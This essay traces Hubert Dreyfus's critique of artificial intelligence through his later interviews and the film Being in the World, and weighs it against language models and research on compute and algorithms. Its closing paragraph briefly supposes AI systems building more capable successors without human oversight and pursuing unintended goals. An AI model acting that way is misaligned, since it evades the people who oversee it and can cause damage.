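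His broader claims were less accurate. Language models run on digital computers, so judged by performance, they refute his 1967 position. People also talk to them without learning a special vocabulary, contrary to what he expected in 1998.

Martin and Williams see Deep Blue's library of games as a forerunner of language models. Dreyfus had considered exhaustive search, mathematical shortcuts and rules of thumb obtained from experts, but he overlooked the possibility that a machine might use records of what experts had done, without anyone explaining why they did it. Deep Blue looked up such records, while a language model learns from a much larger collection of human writing.

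*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) takes the success of large language models (LLMs) as support for Dreyfus. Cheng argues that if human-readable rules could describe everything an LLM does, those rules would amount to an expert system. Expert systems have always been weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But the weakness of past expert systems doesn't show that all possible ones are weaker, and rules that described an LLM completely would, by definition, perform as well as the LLM. Nobody has matched LLMs by writing rules, which is good evidence for Dreyfus's practical point but doesn't prove that it's impossible. Cheng also borrows Dreyfus's idea that skill is a continuous coupling between body and world. LLMs have no bodies, so their success supports Dreyfus's case against rules but weakens his case that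 skill depends on the body.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues, against Dreyfus, that intelligence does not require a body. It addresses an objection it credits to him, that the world contains more information than symbols can carry. It replies that digital environments can be continuous, that a machine can break much of human perception into discrete units, and that combining several kinds of input can make up for the limits of one. This is a reasonable answer about the amount of information, but on the NewsHour Dreyfus was talking about the needs and emotions that make some information matter, and a richer signal does not supply those.

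Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that language models avoid the problem Dreyfus described, in which a rule for relevance needs another rule for applying it. For each word, a model scores how strongly the other words bear on it and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so it can pick out what is relevant without such rules. Shakeri thinks the models still lack care. A model may give one interpretation 60 percent and another 40, but it cannot recognize that a situation calls for commitment. Shakeri also repeats the claim that Dreyfus doubted computers would beat chess champions. The paper openly changes the question from whether the machine can do the task to what it is doing when it does. This objection is very close to the complaint about style that Dennett wanted Dreyfus to renounce in advance. It may be correct, but it can't justify a prediction about performance.

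*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are a structural result of imitating the connections in language without any grounding in lived existence. If so, hallucinations should persist even as training improves. Their existence alone doesn't establish this cause, since a system rewarded for plausible guesses would also produce them.

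Philosophers also disagree about whether the models have tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Budding thinks they can acquire it, in the sense of internal structure that functions systematically without anyone stating it. Collins and Thorne instead locate collective tacit knowledge in communities. Dreyfus would probably have agreed with them, since in 1998 he described the background to communication as a set of shared social skills.

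Researchers can now test relevance directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to language models as a prompt in ordinary prose.

### Does the line between chess and everyday life survive?

Dreyfus was right that the win at chess did not carry over, since Deep Blue's methods did not lead to a machine that could hold a conversation. But the line he drew between formal domains and the rest of human activity no longer marks the limit of what computers can do. They can now hold conversations, which are about as far from a formal domain as anything people do. They can also drive, an activity Dreyfus himself used to show how experts leave rules behind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention in passing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that self-driving cars are now safer than human drivers.

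They instead see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has progressed rapidly. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

This distinction differs from Dreyfus's, though the two can look alike. Chess falls on the easy side of both, but many tasks fall on the easy side of only one. Which kite Jack would make Janet take back is a question about everyday life, but anyone can check the answer. Software is useful in an informal world, and a programmer can often test whether it works. A research paper may deal with a purely formal subject and still be hard to judge, because reviewers have to decide whether the question was worth asking.

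The two distinctions also suggest different causes. Dreyfus thought that machines would fail outside formal domains because nobody could state what makes facts relevant there. That became less important with trained networks, which do not need anyone to state it. But they do need some signal of success to learn from, and open-ended work provides few clear ones. Better ways of judging such work should narrow the chasm if that is its main cause, but they will not be enough if the machines are missing something that people get from having bodies and a stake in the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve.

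## What did he say about AI in his later interviews and on film?

After 2000, Dreyfus spoke of the argument over symbolic AI as finished. "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," he told the writer Nicholas Fearn. Fearn had consulted philosophers around the world for *The Latest Answers to the Oldest Questions*, a survey of contemporary philosophy, according to its publisher, Open Road Media. The remark is easiest to find in an encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, which dates it to 2007. The article gives the same year for Fearn's book, so the two men presumably spoke somewhat earlier. Fearn was not trying to cross-examine anyone, and Mary Furness, who reviewed the book for The Spectator, compared him to a polite ringmaster who gives all his characters a say.

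By "they" Dreyfus meant researchers in symbolic AI. He can't have meant the whole field, because in 2007 he also published "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making It More Heideggerian", which deals with researchers who had already turned away from symbols and rules. One was Rodney Brooks, whose robots reacted directly to their surroundings without building an inner model of them. Dreyfus objected that they responded only to "fixed features" of the environment, so their behaviour was a set of reflexes. He also criticised Pengi, Phil Agre and David Chapman's program for playing a video game. He praised Agre for treating things in terms of what they are for, but found no skill or learning in the program. He applied the same test to this work as to symbolic programs, and found that neither the robots nor Pengi could learn that something new had become relevant.

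Lenat was still pursuing symbolic AI with Cyc, but Minsky agreed that most researchers had stopped trying to give machines common sense, and he was angry about it. He told Wired that AI was "brain dead", and bloggers picked up the remark. According to Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, Minsky said AI had been in this state since the 1970s and complained that the field was avoiding hard problems such as common-sense reasoning, on which Cyc was the one great project. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) adds that he particularly disliked the focus on autonomous robots.

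The remark Dreyfus quoted to Kuhn on Closer to Truth was therefore genuine, but he changed its meaning. He used it to say that the common-sense problem had killed the field, while Minsky was complaining that researchers had neglected the problem. In an article for the magazine Communications of the ACM, Minsky wrote that people should stop blaming machines for their faults and give them more common sense. One of the imaginary critics in that article, the "Humanist", thinks programs are inflexible because they have no hopes, goals or fears. Dreyfus made a similar point about needs and emotions on the NewsHour.

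Dreyfus had won in the sense that symbolic AI no longer dominated the field. The historian and AI researcher Daniel Crevier wrote that time had proven some of his comments accurate. But Pamela McCorduck, who also wrote a history of AI, thought that researchers had moved on bit by bit, in response to particular problems, and owed nothing to Dreyfus.

Abandoning a project doesn't prove that it was impossible, either. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, answer arguments like his with Alan Turing's point that no amount of searching for laws of human behaviour could justify concluding that there are none. This leaves the possibility open, but it gives no reason to expect another attempt at writing the rules to go better.

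### "AI has failed"

According to Closer To Truth, Kuhn's conversation with Dreyfus covered AI as well as God, creation, body and soul, and the meaning of life. Closer To Truth's *metaphysics of consciousness* lists the tribute episode at just under 27 minutes. Kuhn began the separate clip on AI with a view he attributed to people in the field, that enough processors with better software would duplicate human consciousness on a machine, and would soon do so very cheaply.

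Dreyfus replied, "I think AI has failed". He added that it was not even heading towards intelligent behaviour, let alone consciousness. This went further than his comments to Fearn or on the NewsHour, because he didn't limit the verdict to symbolic programs. Yet the reasons he gave Kuhn were about symbolic programs: the theory of mind that researchers had inherited from philosophy, and Minsky's request for a few million more facts.

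He then called learning "the missing thing". This was already wrong about AI in general in 1992, when he appeared in a documentary alongside Pomerleau, whose network had learned to steer a vehicle. He may have had only symbolic AI in mind, or he may have meant the ability to learn what is relevant, which he had found missing in Pengi. He was more generous in his books than in the clip, which on its own gives the impression that he rejected the whole field. According to the encyclopedia article, he accepted in 1992 that methods without explicit symbols could capture some of the "tendencies" and "attitudes" he thought essential to intelligence.

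Others were also calling AI a failure around this time. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) described the field as "a tale of failure" when measured against its founders' ambitions. It cited Minsky's 1967 forecast that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. It made an exception for specialized programs such as Deep Blue and credited AI with reviving philosophers' interest in the mind. Dreyfus made no such exceptions in the published excerpts.

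### Could more powerful chips produce intelligence?

Dreyfus told Kuhn that, according to the latest idea, researchers will be able to build a mind once a chip holds as many bits as the brain stores. He said this sounded to him like "sheer madness and desperation".

Kuhn had described a stronger view than this one, because he had included improved software. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, wanted to combine faster computers with a simulation of the brain's neurons. It would have been inconsistent for Dreyfus to call that madness, since he had said in 1997 that he saw no reason why such a machine would not be intelligent. He may have discussed software with Kuhn, but Mind Matters printed only selections from the interview and left out part of it just before this passage.

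Dreyfus was right to reject the view he did describe. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes much of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the industry, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, a figure outsiders had generally overestimated. Anthropic has not published which algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

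California's AI safety act, SB 53, also uses the amount of computing as a rough measure of ability. It sets the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10^26 operations in training. Some very capable models may now fall outside the rules because their developers trained them efficiently. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed cutting the threshold to a tenth of that level.

Researchers can also get much more out of the same computing power by choosing better examples for a model to learn from. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from different years. The combinations were trained with up to 10^19 operations and tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, improvements in the data made training 12 times more efficient, while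 improvements in the models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiment was tiny by commercial standards and covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

In a second stage, reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, gets feedback and corrects its mistakes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. This training is more like Dreyfus's learner driver improving with practice than like adding storage to a chip.

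Dreyfus was wrong, however, if he meant that the power of the chips hardly mattered. McCandlish says that computing power is still important for AI research and development. The effects of chips and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithms help much only at a large scale. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design makes a training run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Researchers with slow computers might try such a design, see almost no benefit and drop it. Faster chips may therefore have been necessary for the success of neural networks, even though chips alone could not have produced it.

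Dennett made a more careful case for scale in his own interview for Closer to Truth. He recalled that Descartes thought no machine could hold an intelligent conversation, because people can understand a practically unlimited number of sentences and Descartes could not imagine a mechanism that would do this. Now that people can take seriously a machine with "a trillion moving parts", Dennett said, "All bets are off". He meant only that Descartes's sense of what machines could do was no longer a reason to rule out a machine that converses, not that a trillion parts would be enough. Language models have since shown that he was right about conversation.

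### Behaviour and consciousness

Dreyfus told Kuhn that AI programs did not behave intelligently and that they were not conscious, meaning that they had no inner experience. These are separate claims, but he connected them by saying that AI had tried only to make machines behave like people, and that a machine which fails even at that "darn well must fail to be conscious". He said that everybody agreed with this.

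A newborn baby doesn't behave like an adult, and a completely paralysed person may not behave at all, yet both can have experiences. A machine's failure to act like a person therefore takes away one reason for thinking it conscious, but doesn't prove that it isn't. Machines can now do much of what Dreyfus said they couldn't, so his argument no longer gives a reason to deny that they are conscious, but their success doesn't prove that they are.

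At the end of the clip he called consciousness the hardest question. He said that nobody had any idea how matter could produce it, that computers were not helping "one bit", and that people should keep quiet until they had one. This advice conflicts with his own certainty that the machines were not conscious, because nobody can know which other physical systems can produce experience without knowing how a brain does.

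Minsky held nearly the opposite view. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, by the science journalist John Horgan, reports that Minsky called consciousness a "trivial" issue that he had already solved. He considered it a kind of short-term memory, a crude system for keeping records. By that standard, he said, a computer program that lets people retrace its processing is "extremely conscious", and much more so than a human. But Kuhn and Dreyfus were asking a different question, why anything feels like something, and a record of past steps doesn't explain that.

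Mind Matters presents the interview as an attack on physicalism, the view that consciousness is entirely physical. Its publisher, the Walter Bradley Center, promotes the idea that human beings are exceptional, so it has an interest in that reading. In the printed excerpts, Dreyfus says that nobody understands how matter produces consciousness, but he doesn't deny that it does.

### The conversations with Harry Kreisler

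Conversations with History is a series of filmed interviews with prominent intellectuals, produced by Berkeley's Institute of International Studies, according to Guernica. The one that deals with AI is Kreisler's 2005 interview with Dreyfus alone. No independent account of what Dreyfus said in it has turned up, so it can't be used to date the change in his tone between the NewsHour and Closer to Truth.

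UCTV's summary of the second interview, released on 23 May 2011, doesn't mention AI. Dreyfus and Kelly discussed how different ages had decided what was sacred, using Homer, Jesus and Melville as examples. They considered the present an age of nihilism, in which people no longer feel that anything matters more than anything else. They ended by naming heroism, athletics and craftsmanship as remaining sources of meaning. Dreyfus had long said that programmers could not write down the kind of skill athletes and craftspeople have, but here he and Kelly valued it for what it does for people.

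### *Being in the World*

Tao Ruspoli's first philosophy course was with Dreyfus, on existentialism in literature and film, and it inspired Ruspoli to become a filmmaker. According to Synthetic Zero, a blog that carried a description of the documentary, Ruspoli then took all of Dreyfus's courses and graduated in 1998. On returning to Berkeley, Ruspoli decided to make a film to bring these ideas to people outside universities. Dreyfus introduced Ruspoli to former students who had become professors, including Kelly, Taylor Carman, Mark Wrathall, Iain Thomson and John Haugeland, who had defended Dreyfus against Bernard Williams in 1974.

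The crew interviewed the philosophers first and then looked for masters in other fields who could illustrate what they had said. According to the distributor, Alive Mind Cinema, Ruspoli chose the flamenco musician and poet Manuel Molina, the Creole cook Leah Chase and the Japanese carpenter Hiroshi Sakaguchi, among others. The film also features jazz musicians who improvise. A review in Spirituality & Practice describes how Dreyfus contrasts Descartes, who separated the mind from the body, with Heidegger, who started from people already living in the world. The reviewer thought the portraits made Heidegger's ideas clear and that complete beginners would enjoy the film.

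Skilled coping is the idea that connects the philosophers with the cook and the carpenter. In Dreyfus's case against AI it had a negative role: experts act without rules, so programmers cannot get the rules from them. The film turns it into a description of how people live, in roughly these steps:

1. People normally act without deliberating, as when they recognize a face or find the right thing to say.
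2. They fall back on explicit, step-by-step reasoning when a difficult problem makes them stop.
3. Practical skill therefore comes first, and explicit knowledge depends on it. Dreyfus's colleague Sluga put this idea at the centre of his reading of Heidegger.
4. Someone who masters a craft learns to respond to what the work requires, and this can give a life meaning and bring a community together.

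The first three steps explain why Dreyfus thought symbolic AI was wrong to start with the reasoning people use when their ordinary skill isn't enough. The fourth is a claim about what is worth doing, and it does not depend on any prediction about computers. Even if a robot could cook as well as Leah Chase, her cooking would still matter to her and to the people who ate it.

Improvisation is the film's best example for Dreyfus's purposes because it is hard to explain as a fixed reaction to a fixed feature. A jazz musician has to respond within moments to something the other players may never have played before. A habit can be as automatic as a reflex, and Dreyfus had criticized Brooks's robots for having only reflexes.

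The film is weak evidence about how skill works, though. Ruspoli picked the masters because they fitted the philosophers' ideas, so the masters could hardly have contradicted those ideas. A camera can show a carpenter's fluent movements but not what produces them. Dennett told Kuhn that researchers should treat people's reports about their own minds as evidence of what they believe, without assuming that the beliefs are true. Dreyfus's description of skill has some independent support from psychology. The encyclopedia article cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on two ways of solving problems, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. But their research doesn't show that a machine couldn't have a fast, intuitive system too.

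Dreyfus described his own career in similar terms. In the interview replayed by At World's End, he said that he had never chosen his subjects but had been drawn into them. RAND called him, and later publishers did. "I just get battered around by nice things," he said. He compared this with Kierkegaard's idea of a passionate commitment, which is always risky but can be rewarding. In writing about computers, he had risked making a fool of himself. For Dreyfus, the possibility of loss was part of what made a commitment worthwhile. He drew no comparison with machines, but this helps to explain what he thought they lacked.

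The film's complaint about technology is cultural. Its synopsis for the Brooklyn Film Festival warns that the technological age threatens to make obsolete the ways masters gather their communities. The danger is that people will stop practising the crafts, and even quite stupid machines could cause that.

### Did he discuss superintelligent machines?

Dreyfus does not discuss danger from superintelligent machines in the published remarks from these recordings, though he may have done so in one of his many other interviews. Sluga writes that ethics and political philosophy lay outside Dreyfus's range. This claim is a little too strong, given Dreyfus's 1996 interview on ethical expertise, but it fits the lack of any comment on how societies should control powerful machines.

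Dreyfus told Kuhn that AI was not even heading towards intelligent behaviour, which implied that nobody needed to worry about machines that were too intelligent. That claim has failed, so it is no longer a reason not to worry. His doubts about consciousness are not a reason either. Kaplan, for example, wants to prevent AI systems from building more capable successors without human oversight, because researchers are still unsure how to make such systems pursue the goals people intend. A system could do damage by pursuing the wrong goals whether or not it had any experiences.
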